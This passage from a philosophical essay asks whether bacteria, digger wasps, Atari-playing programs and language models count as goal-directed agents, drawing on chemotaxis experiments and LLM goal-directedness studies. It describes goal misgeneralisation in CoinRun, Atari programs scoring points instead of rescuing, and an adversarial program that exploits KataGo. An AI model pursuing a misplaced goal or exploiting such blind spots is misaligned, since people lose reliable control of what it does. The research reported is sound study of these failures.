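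Many people will find it easier to give up the theory than to believe that Swampman does nothing when he walks out of the swamp and asks for a towel. A defender can say that history matters for other things we care about, such as banknotes, where a perfect copy is a forgery because of where it came from. But a banknote's status depends on an institution that keeps track of origins. Agency is supposed to help explain what a system does, and two identical programs will do the same things for as long as they run, whatever their origins.

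Butlin's 2022 account also faces a practical difficulty, because developers often train a small language model on the outputs of a larger one. If the larger model learned from reward on long tasks, then on this account it acts, while the small model that learned to imitate it does not, even if both run the same tests and make the same repair. Copying the larger model's weights onto a second computer would presumably preserve its agency, because those weights came from the right kind of learning. The small model's behaviour also comes from that learning, but less directly. Butlin distinguishes systems whose own training was sensitive to consequences from those whose training data merely came from such a system. The distinction is clear, but it's hard to see why it should decide whether a system is an agent.

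Dung holds that an account of agency should not depend on whether a system evolved, was designed or arose in some other way. Yet he follows Butlin in requiring that even the simplest planning be learned, while letting us infer long-term planning from behaviour alone. The mimic would therefore pass the behavioural test without meeting the learning requirement.

Someone who likes the instrumental view but not its dependence on history could instead ask whether the system would change what it does if its outputs stopped having their usual effects. We could test this without any record of the system's training. A language model that reads the results of its commands might pass, while a frozen game-playing system might not.

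## Experiments that change the surroundings of bacteria, wasps and game-playing programs

If a behaviour serves a goal, it should adjust when the surroundings change but the goal stays the same. Someone walking to a shop who finds the street closed will take another street, whereas a clockwork toy that meets a wall keeps walking into it. On an open street both seem to be heading somewhere, and the difference shows only when something blocks the way. Experimenters have run this kind of test on insects since the nineteenth century and on computer programs more recently.

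Experimenters can run this test without knowing how a system was trained or how it evolved, but they must know its goal before they can say that a behaviour has failed to serve it. Every system fails in some situations, so one failure doesn't show that a system lacks agency. People who know there is a power cut, for example, still flip the light switch when they enter a room.

### How a bacterium finds food

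The bacterium is philosophers' standard example of basic agency, and biologists understand its swimming in great detail. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes two movements in *E. coli*. The bacterium runs, or swims roughly straight, when it rotates its flagella counter-clockwise. When it briefly rotates them clockwise, it tumbles and ends up pointing in a more or less random direction. The way it combines runs and tumbles produces chemotaxis, which is movement toward or away from a chemical.

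Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*, reproduce the 1972 paper in which Howard Berg and Douglas Brown timed these movements with a microscope that automatically followed a single cell. In a uniform solution, ordinary cells ran for an average of 0.86 seconds and tumbled for 0.14 seconds, and their direction changed by an average of 68 degrees from one run to the next. Cells changed direction less often when swimming up a gradient of serine, an amino acid that attracts them, but at these concentrations those swimming down it moved just as they did in a uniform solution. So the bacterium prolongs runs that happen to take it up the gradient rather than steering toward food.

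Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland calculated in 1972 that in a gradient bacteria readily follow, the concentrations of attractant at the two ends of a cell 2 micrometres long differ by only one part in 10,000. A small volume of fluid at each end might contain 60 molecules of the attractant, fluctuating randomly by about √60, or roughly 8. These fluctuations would be much larger than the difference between the ends, so it is not obvious how such a small cell can detect that conditions are improving.

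Macnab and Koshland therefore suspected that the cell compares concentrations over time. To test this, they mixed *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, into a solution with a different concentration of serine within a fifth of a second. The new concentration was uniform, so a cell that compared its two ends would have found no difference to respond to. But after a rise from 0 to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam unusually smoothly, and after some rises they took as long as five minutes to return to normal. After a fall from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled frequently and recovered in about 12 seconds.

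Segall, Block and Berg worked out how far back the comparison reaches in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986). They tethered *E. coli* cells and exposed them to controlled changes in concentration. The cells gave positive weight to the past second and negative weight to the three seconds before it, and responded to the difference. In a simplified form,

D = (average over the last second) − (average over the previous three seconds)

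and the cell is less likely to tumble when D is positive. Suppose the concentration has been rising by 1 unit per second and is now 10. The last second averages 9.5 and the previous three average 7.5, so D is 2. In a uniform solution D is 0, whether the concentration is 10 or 1,000. *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments*, a simulation study, expresses the same property as

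∫₀^∞ R(t) dt = 0

where R(t) is the weight the cell gives to the concentration t seconds ago. Because the weights add up to zero, a steady concentration has no lasting effect, however high it is.

In another experiment, reported in *Bacterial Chemotaxis in an Optical Trap*, researchers moved the cell instead of the chemical. They held a single *Vibrio* bacterium with optical tweezers, which grip small objects with light, and dragged it through the fluid. Its motor stopped reversing altogether when they pulled it toward a source of serine and reversed frequently when they pulled it away, as if the cell had swum in those directions itself.

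These results are mixed for the bacterium. It adjusts its swimming when the gradient changes, but Macnab and Koshland's cells also swam smoothly through a uniform solution, where doing so led to nothing better. In ordinary surroundings, a rising concentration usually means that the cell is heading toward more of the chemical. The cells responded the same way when rapid mixing caused the rise instead.

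Bacteria also change their surroundings. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir of the biochemist Julius Adler (2025) describes an experiment in which he placed *E. coli* at the centre of a soft gel containing attractants that the cells could consume. The cells created a gradient by using up the supply around them. Adler's group also isolated mutants that swam vigorously but did not respond to chemicals. One of these, M353, changed its environment as much as a normal cell did by consuming the serine around it, but then spread at random. Situated interaction requires that a system alter its surroundings and that the altered surroundings guide its next movements. M353 is a useful control because it shows that the first can happen without the second.

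### Attraction to food the cell cannot use

In a 1969 article that Lecuit also reproduces, Adler asked whether bacteria swimming toward food detect the chemical itself or the energy they get from it. He put the end of a fine tube containing a chemical into a suspension of *E. coli*, waited an hour and counted the cells inside the tube.

Some chemicals that nourish the bacteria did not attract them. Serine drew about 194,000 cells into the tube, while pyruvate, which the cell makes from serine and readily metabolises, drew no more than the usual background number. Adler also tested mutants that lacked three enzymes needed to use the sugar galactose. These mutants could not benefit from galactose but were still strongly attracted to it. He concluded that a cell need not metabolise a chemical extensively to be attracted to it, and that metabolising it is not enough to produce attraction.

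Adler's mutant bacteria are awkward for the enactive approach. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a bacterium's norms come from its precariousness, so sugar is good for it because its metabolism depends on sugar. But the mutants swam toward galactose just as readily when their metabolism could not use it. The swimming is apparently not caused by what makes sugar good for the cell.

An enactivist can reply that the mutant's swimming counts as a failure because it does nothing to keep the cell alive. That seems right, so Adler's finding does not refute the enactive account of where norms come from. But it does show that the source of a norm is distinct from the mechanism for following it. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) treats the relation between the two as a central problem.

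If swimming toward galactose counts as pursuing food because galactose fed the mutant's ancestors, then the norm comes from natural selection rather than from the cell's present organisation, where the enactive approach was supposed to find it. An account that relied on ancestors would also make it harder to dismiss a program's goals because they come from its training.

Later experiments have strengthened the enactivists' case. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, two of whom helped write *Defining Agency*, review evidence that metabolism continually influences swimming in some bacteria. The clearest example is *Azospirillum brasilense*. It is not attracted to chemicals that resemble its food but that it cannot metabolise. If experimenters block its use of one attractant, it stops swimming toward that attractant but still responds to others. If it already has another usable food, it stops responding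 to all the attractants researchers have studied.

Adler found that glycerol, which *E. coli* metabolises extensively, did not attract it. But Igor Zhulin and collaborators later observed it moving toward glycerol at similar concentrations. Its movement toward oxygen also depends on metabolism. *E. coli* therefore seems to have at least two ways of finding what it needs, one that responds to particular chemicals and one that responds to how well its metabolism is working.

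Egbert and colleagues simulated the second way in its simplest form. Their artificial cell has no sensors, but its chance of tumbling rises in proportion to the amount of a substance its own metabolism makes. It therefore tumbles in place where its metabolism is doing well and moves on where it is not. The simulated cells gathered around usable food, stopped gathering around it when the experimenters blocked its use, and avoided places where a toxin slowed their metabolism. When two resources and a toxin overlapped, they collected where the combination was best for their metabolism. The simulation shows that such a mechanism could work, but not that real bacteria have it.

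In another simulation, reported in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) found that cells that responded only to their surroundings and cells that responded only to their metabolism each failed, in some situations, to do what would have prolonged their lives. A simple switch between the two mechanisms could combine them effectively.

Blocking a cell's use of a chemical is probably the best test we have of whether its behaviour serves self-maintenance. *A. brasilense* passes this test, but *E. coli* fails it for galactose. *A. brasilense* would therefore be a better example of a bacterium whose swimming is sensitive to its own needs than *E. coli*, which philosophers usually choose.

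### Whether a single bacterium learns

The idea that microbes might know something about their world is old, as Lyon (2015) points out, and still controversial. Part of the difficulty is that words such as "memory" and "adaptation" have several meanings. *E. coli* has a memory in the sense that what happened three seconds ago affects what it does now. It also adapts, in the sense that its receptors recover their sensitivity after the concentration changes, which depends on a chemical process called methylation. According to *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, mutants with defective methylation do not make the short-term comparison between past and present concentrations, and they failed to adapt for as long as 12 seconds after a small step in concentration.

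Neither of these is learning in Butlin's sense, which requires a system to change its responses because of what its earlier responses led to. Once the cell has recovered, it responds to the next rise in serine as it did to the first. Adler's mutants apparently never learned that galactose was useless, and the four-second comparison gave them no way to learn it.

A bacterium's history can have longer effects. Prompted by reports that past experience alters what attracts some real bacteria, Egbert and colleagues simulated cells that could not at first use a certain resource. Some of the cells wandered into an area containing another compound and absorbed it. They could then metabolise the resource, and they began to gather around it. The encounter changed what these cells approached in a way that fit their needs. It did so because the absorbed compound became part of a metabolism that already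 controlled their movement, not because the cells tried out different responses and kept the ones that worked.

A single *E. coli* adjusts its behavior from moment to moment without learning, much as a game-playing program with frozen weights changes its moves when the screen changes.

### The digger wasp

Insects can do much more than bacteria, but philosophers' favourite anecdote about them describes an insect failing to adjust. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in, comes out and pulls it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. According to the anecdote, she will repeat this however many times the cricket is moved. Dennett used the anecdote repeatedly over 30 years,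 and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket 40 times. But he also reported that wasps in another colony of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. Later observers also got mixed results.

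| Observers | Wasps | What happened when they moved the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | In some colonies, the wasps repeated the routine for as long as he continued; in another, they broke out after two or three trials |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, about 1900 | An American *Sphex* | She broke out on each of three days, after seven repeats at most |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | They repeated the routine up to 20 times, then broke out |
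| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | They broke out after three or four repeats at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 great golden diggers | 12 repeated the routine all 15 times, 10 broke out, 5 gave up looking for the prey and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The contrary evidence disappeared as writers retold the story. A popular biology book from 1931 described Fabre's 40 trials and, in the same paragraph, the Peckhams' wasp that broke out of the routine. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, apparently took the story from this book in 1963, but he left out the Peckhams and did not name Fabre. Dennett and Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge, and others quoted them.

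Even the wasps that never broke out of the routine are not clearly failing. Some wasps turn around inside the burrow so that they can come out head first and grab the prey, which makes going back in part of their method. Jane Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and re-entering the nest helped because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. An observer who assumes that the wasp only has to get the cricket inside will see 15 visits as rigid and wasteful, but they may be a worthwhile precaution if she also has to avoid blocking the tunnel.

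Even Fabre's most stubborn wasp looked around for the cricket each time he moved it, found it and brought it back. She followed a fixed order of steps but adjusted them to where the cricket was, which a clockwork toy would not have done.

Baerends found much more flexibility in how the same wasp feeds its larvae. *A. adriaansei* looks after several nests at once and brings caterpillars to each over several days. Baerends replaced natural nests with plaster ones so he could change the number of caterpillars inside. When a wasp inspected a nest, the size of the larva and the number of caterpillars left affected how many more she brought, and the effect of one inspection could last into the next day. So the species that needed up to 20 trials to break out of one routine could also remember what each of several nests required. Either experiment alone would have given a very misleading impression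 of the animal.

### Altered Atari games

Experimenters can test many changes at once on machines, which makes them less likely to generalize from one vivid failure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested game-playing programs on altered versions of the Atari games they had trained on. Earlier studies had often made the games harder, so a program might have done badly because of the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues mostly made the games easier. They did not have the games' source code, so they changed values in the console's memory while a game was running.

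In *Freeway*, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and in the altered version all the cars stand still. In *Frostbite*, the player jumps between moving blocks of ice, which are lined up and stationary in the altered version. One altered version of *Space Invaders* moves the protective shields by one to three pixels, which people often don't notice.

The programs included DQN and several later designs, such as PPO and IMPALA. Each had trained on 200 million frames of the original game. Blüml and colleagues then tested them, without further training, on 17 games and about 30 variations. They also recruited about 130 people, without selecting for skill at video games, and gave each person a single game. The participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15.

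The participants played 15 games and did better on the altered version of 13. They did slightly worse on *Bank Heist*, where the change added police cars that constantly chased the player, and clearly worse on *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze was different. IMPALA's performance fell by more than half on 10 of the 15, and the other programs that learned from raw pixels did worse still. Programs that first identify the objects on the screen did better. Changes of colour hardly affected their performance, but most changes to how the game worked did affect it.

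In *Pong*, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer opponent moves its own paddle to follow the ball. The opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always level with the ball, and programs learn to use that paddle's position to work out where the ball is. When Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, which should make the game no harder, the programs performed worse. A common technique for highlighting the parts of the screen that influence a program had marked the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily have concluded that the program was tracking the ball in the normal way.

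The *Pong* program and Adler's mutant made much the same mistake. The opponent's paddle reliably indicates where the ball is in ordinary *Pong*, just as galactose reliably indicates usable food for a normal cell. The experimenters made both signs unreliable, but the program and the mutant kept responding to them.

Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations because most programs did badly on them and the researchers expected people to do well. Their results therefore show that a large gap between people and programs exists, but not how often an arbitrary change would produce one. Part of the gap arose because the human players could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the programs could not. An earlier paper, *HackAtari* (2024), confirmed that programs can learn altered games if they train on them. People also came to *Freeway* already knowing that parked cars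 are harmless.

A large drop does not necessarily mean bad play either. Researchers often put scores from different games on a common scale:

normalised score = (program's score − random score) / (expert human's score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human expert gets 1. IMPALA lost much of its advantage over the expert on the altered games, but it still averaged above 1.

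The programs' goals are also less obvious than we assume in the experiment. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo has to reach her baby while monkeys throw coconuts at her, and the player gets points for punching the monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that programs put fighting the monkeys ahead of the rescue, and regard this as a misalignment with human goals, but the programs were trained to score points. If we remove the monkeys and a program doesn't go to the baby, it has failed at the designers' goal, but it may never have had that goal.

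The designs ranged from DQN to ones published in 2025, but every program specialized in one game. The results are a fair guide to programs of that kind, but we can learn little from them about general-purpose language models, which researchers have tested for goals in simple grid worlds.

### Misplaced goals and unusual opponents

Changing the surroundings in *Pong* made the program play badly. Langosco and colleagues described a different kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the program often ran past it and carried on to the end of the level. The program still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it was not using that skill to get the coin.

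This program still had a goal in the sense that its movements were organised toward reaching the end of the level, and it overcame obstacles on the way. Observers had misidentified that goal, and they could not have discovered their mistake while the coin and the end of the level were in the same place. Moving the coin settles whether the program is better described as seeking the coin or seeking the end of the level, but not whether it has a goal in the sense an enactivist would require.

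The Go result was the most surprising, because Go programs were far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The rules, the board and the goal stayed the same, and only the opponent's style was unusual. The attacking program led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late. The attacker lost to human amateurs, yet it consistently beat KataGo. People could also learn the trick and win with it.

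Developers responded by training Go programs on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. The defences helped against known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

KataGo had beaten strong players in positions that no one had seen before, so it could clearly adjust to an enormous range of play, and this result doesn't show that it was merely reciting moves. But the range had a gap that no one would have suspected from its record against normal opponents. An attacker that can play against a frozen program as often as it likes has a good chance of finding such a gap. No one has been able to test a human champion's brain in this way, so we don't know how many similar gaps people have.

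### What brittleness shows

A high score in one setting doesn't show which features of that setting a system relies on. Two programs could have identical records in ordinary *Pong* even if one follows the ball and the other follows the opponent's paddle. Only a change to the game, such as making the opponent motionless, would reveal the difference. If a system fails after such a change, that is strong evidence that its competence is narrower than it looked.

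Failure after a small change is much weaker evidence against agency. If agency required coping with every small change, galactose would disqualify *E. coli*, and a moved grasshopper would disqualify 12 of Brockmann's wasps. The Atari programs may well be more brittle than organisms, since a shift of only a few pixels can make them fail, whereas *E. coli* follows gradients across a huge range of concentrations. But this is a difference of degree, and it varies from task to task within a single animal, so it doesn't separate all organisms from all machines.

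Whether a system revises its behaviour after failure might be a better criterion, but it doesn't separate organisms from machines. A frozen program will lose to the motionless *Pong* opponent in the thousandth game in the same way as in the first, and Adler's mutants likewise went on responding to a sugar they couldn't use. A program that is still training belongs with the wasps that changed their method, as the Peckhams' wasp had done by the eighth trial at the latest. The difference matters for anyone deciding whether to rely on a system in unfamiliar conditions.

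Critics who want to grant basic agency to *E. coli* and deny it to a game-playing program therefore need a different reason. They can still appeal to self-maintenance, because *E. coli* builds the receptors that cause its errors, while a *Pong* program does not build its own network. Experiments that move a cricket, a coin or a paddle cannot test this difference, because it concerns how the two systems are made.

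## Experiments that measure whether language models pursue goals

A language model can attempt almost any task described to it, so researchers can give it a goal in words and see whether it succeeds. With a wasp or an Atari program, they have to infer the goal from behaviour. But success is a poor measure of how far a model pursues a goal, because it also depends on skill. A beginner at chess may think hard about every move and still lose, while a grandmaster playing a child may hardly look at the board and win.

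### Separating effort from skill

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure the two separately. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-use return − random return)

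The return is the system's average result on the task. The random return is what it would get by acting at random, and the full-use return is what it would get by fully using its abilities. A system that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

Suppose a model has five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Two blocks chosen at random average 15 cm together, and someone who knew every height exactly would average 17.5 cm. The model can only measure roughly, but its measuring skill would yield 17.2 cm if it used that skill fully. In fact its towers average 16.1 cm. Its score is

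(16.1 − 15) / (17.2 − 15) = 1.1 / 2.2 = 0.5

A second model might build equally tall towers but measure so badly that it could not do any better. That model would score 1.

To find the full-use return, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. For the tower task, they asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts, each time adding similar errors to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. They did the same for three other tasks.

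| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Starting from known heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Build the two towers move by move, with a 20 percent chance that an action goes wrong and a 20 percent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia | The same three, and building a specified arrangement |
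| Combined | Measure the blocks first, then plan and build | All of these |

The measurements were noisy, with a typical error of about a tenth of the block's height. The instructions explained that repeated measurements would help. Averaging four readings, for example, halves the typical error.

### What eight models did with the blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model did every task and every separate ability test 30 times for each number of blocks (three, four and five). The researchers dropped runs that a model had not finished after about 100 steps, which happened occasionally with the smaller models.

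Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they still seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. At least three of these readings were too high, since no block was taller than 10 cm. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it went ahead without them and did not find the best arrangement.

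A model's score differed from its success at the task. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly on it because they built about as well as they had in the separate test. GPT-4o scored lower because it built specified towers almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than the other models on the larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, this order also mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a 15-block tower after it fell.

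Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and shorter ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. But encouragement came nowhere near closing the gap between what the model did and what it could have done.

Everitt and colleagues interpret the gap as a lack of motivation, but they also discuss other explanations. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 20 times. A cook who weighs flour to the gram when that is her only task may estimate it by eye when she has a whole dinner to make. She still wants the dinner to be good, but she also wants to serve it on time. The score counts only the goal in the instructions, so a system that balances that goal against others will look less goal-directed than it is.

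A low score might also mean that the model lacks an ability that none of the separate tests covers, such as recognising when a rough measurement isn't good enough. The transcripts are evidence against part of this explanation, because the models nearly always understood that they should measure first and then compare arrangements. But on the tasks with two towers, they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best one.

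A high score is weak evidence of agency. A ten-line program that measured every block 50 times and stacked the two tallest would score 1, because it would be using all the skill it had. So would a pocket calculator that added a long column of figures as accurately as it added two. The formula measures how fully a system's abilities serve a goal it is assumed to have. This is useful for comparing language models, but it doesn't show whether any of them should be classed with the bacterium.

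### A reasoning model in a grid

All eight models are now several generations old. Everitt and colleagues did not run any of them as a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. They tried some reasoning models but left them out because they often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for the real ones.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B a full text map of a grid of open squares and walls, and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from empty rooms to mazes. The researchers counted how many of the model's moves lay on a shortest route.

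All the moves did in empty grids, and 67 percent did in the most maze-like ones. We would expect this decline from limited skill, so it is weak evidence about goals. Arghal and colleagues therefore also changed the grids without changing their difficulty. They rotated each grid by 90 degrees, reflected it, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. A program that had only learned to head for the bottom right corner, as the CoinRun program had learned to run to the end of the level, would have failed these tests.

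The researchers then added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still collected the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were toward the key. Another set of grids had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key 67 percent of the time.

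The useless keys resemble the galactose that attracted Adler's mutant bacteria. Keys usually help in games, and Arghal and colleagues suspect that associations from training competed with the goal in the prompt. The comparison with the locked door matters more for agency, because it shows that the model's behaviour depended largely on what the key would make possible. The model took the key in every run where the key was useful and left it in 83 percent of the runs where the door was missing. This is close to the test in *Discovering Agents*, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The evidence is limited to one model and one kind of puzzle, and the prompt explained what keys and doors do.

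Reasoning models did much worse when they could see only the squares near them and had to explore to find the rest. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger OpenAI model, both retraced their steps and returned to dead ends, and GPT-OSS-20B also ran into walls. Both reasoned mostly about the next step and hardly at all about where they had been. Arghal and colleagues suspected that the models lacked practice at such problems, and they left these grids out of the main study because they couldn't tell a lack of skill from a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues designed their formula to address this difficulty, but nobody has yet split maze exploration into abilities that can be tested separately, as Everitt's team did for tower-building.

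### Looking for goals inside the model

Behaviour in the grid can also be misleading. Someone who walks confidently in the wrong direction may not want to reach the station, or she may want to reach it but have the wrong map. We can't tell which without knowing what map she is using, so Arghal and colleagues used probes to look for GPT-OSS-20B's map of the grid.

As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from those numbers. Here, the probe received the activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square contained the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. If a probe does this well on grids it was not trained on, the activations must contain information about the layout.

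The best probe classified about 70 percent of squares correctly. It was poor at identifying walls, but it located the model and the goal to within two steps on average, even in the largest grids. A simpler probe, which could only compute a weighted sum of the activations, classified 39 percent of squares correctly on grids where the better one reached 76 percent. The activations therefore contained the information, but not in a simple form.

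The researchers next compared the model's moves with the decoded maps. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 58 percent would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of the matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is correct. The decoded maps also accounted for the moves less well overall, with about 83 percent of moves correct on the decoded maps and 87 percent on the real grids. The decoded maps did better than the real grids when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but each added position gives a move another chance to count as correct.

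Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 42 percent of the time from activations recorded before the model began reasoning, and 66 percent from activations recorded afterwards. Random guessing would give 25 percent. From the earlier activations, it predicted the next five moves correctly 7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. Routes through a grid often contain straight stretches, so a fairer baseline might be to guess that the model will keep moving in the same direction. Still, the results suggest that the activations contain a rough plan before the model writes anything, and that reasoning makes the plan more precise about the next move but less precise about later ones.

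Decoding a map does not prove that the model uses it. To show that a network uses information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had decoded the maps had no effect on the model's moves. Changing all the layers together did affect the moves, but only when the change was made at the part of the text that described the grid or just before the move. The experiments were preliminary and leave open whether the decoded maps guide the model at all.

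Even when a model uses a map, a goal represented in it may not be the model's own. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A language model that continues the story has to represent what Linda and David want, but that doesn't mean the model wants the job. A probe that found "wants the job" in its activations would be detecting its representation of David's desire. Similarly, the model has to represent where the goal square is in the grid just to understand the prompt. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* challenges the search for internal representations that could count as beliefs, desires and intentions, and argues that we should study behaviour first.

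### Goals as predictions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) rely on behaviour alone. They start from Dennett's intentional stance and ask how much better we can predict what a system does by supposing it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. There is cheese at one end, and the mouse can see which end. It runs toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. To test the hypothesis that it wants cheese, we give cheese a value of +1 and no cheese a value of −1, and predict that

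probability of running toward the cheese = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

Here β measures how reliably the mouse acts on its goal. If β is 0, the mouse is equally likely to run either way, and as β grows, its probability of choosing the cheese approaches 1. The β that best fits the mouse is the natural logarithm of 2. This gives a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8 of choosing the cheese, which matches what the mouse does.

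The measure is the average logarithm of the probability we gave to what the mouse actually did, minus the same average for random guessing:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always ran to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that ran at random would score 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69 too, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative in such cases.

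The predictive measure and Everitt and colleagues' formula can give the same animal different scores. Suppose the mouse is short-sighted and runs to the right end 80 percent of the time because that is the best it can do. Its average return is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is also its full-use return, so Everitt and colleagues' formula gives it a perfect 1. The predictive measure gives it 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, because that measure assesses how much evidence the behaviour provides that the mouse has a goal, and clumsy behaviour provides less.

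A program's score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on programs moving through a grid of 4 × 10 squares with a cliff along one edge, where wind sometimes blew the program toward the cliff. When they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, a program that played perfectly scored lower for pursuing that goal, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

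To use the measure, we must choose which outcomes the goal could concern. If we include the system's own outputs, any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the highest possible score, because we can credit it with the goal of producing exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very informative. We would need to consider something the text affects, such as whether a program passes its tests or a user changes her mind. A low score may mean only that we considered the wrong outcome. The calculation also requires running many alternative policies in the system's surroundings, which is easy in a grid of 40 squares but probably impractical for a model that works on the open internet.

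### Whether goal-directedness can be measured at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such method can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether it is based on the system's behaviour or its internals. In their view, a score describes how well some formal model fits the system, and another formal model might fit equally well.

Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples alter the mouse's surroundings. If the grid has no cheese, for instance, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about are equally successful, so success can't distinguish them, and both would score 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest score available, which makes every mouse equally goal-directed. But it seems more natural to conclude that a grid without cheese is a bad place to test whether a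 mouse is looking for cheese, and we can repeat the test with the cheese put back.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, or to win in under an hour. Every goal we test has more specific versions that predict the same behaviour in the test. We can separate any two of them by finding a situation where they lead to different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. But there will always be others that we haven't thought of.

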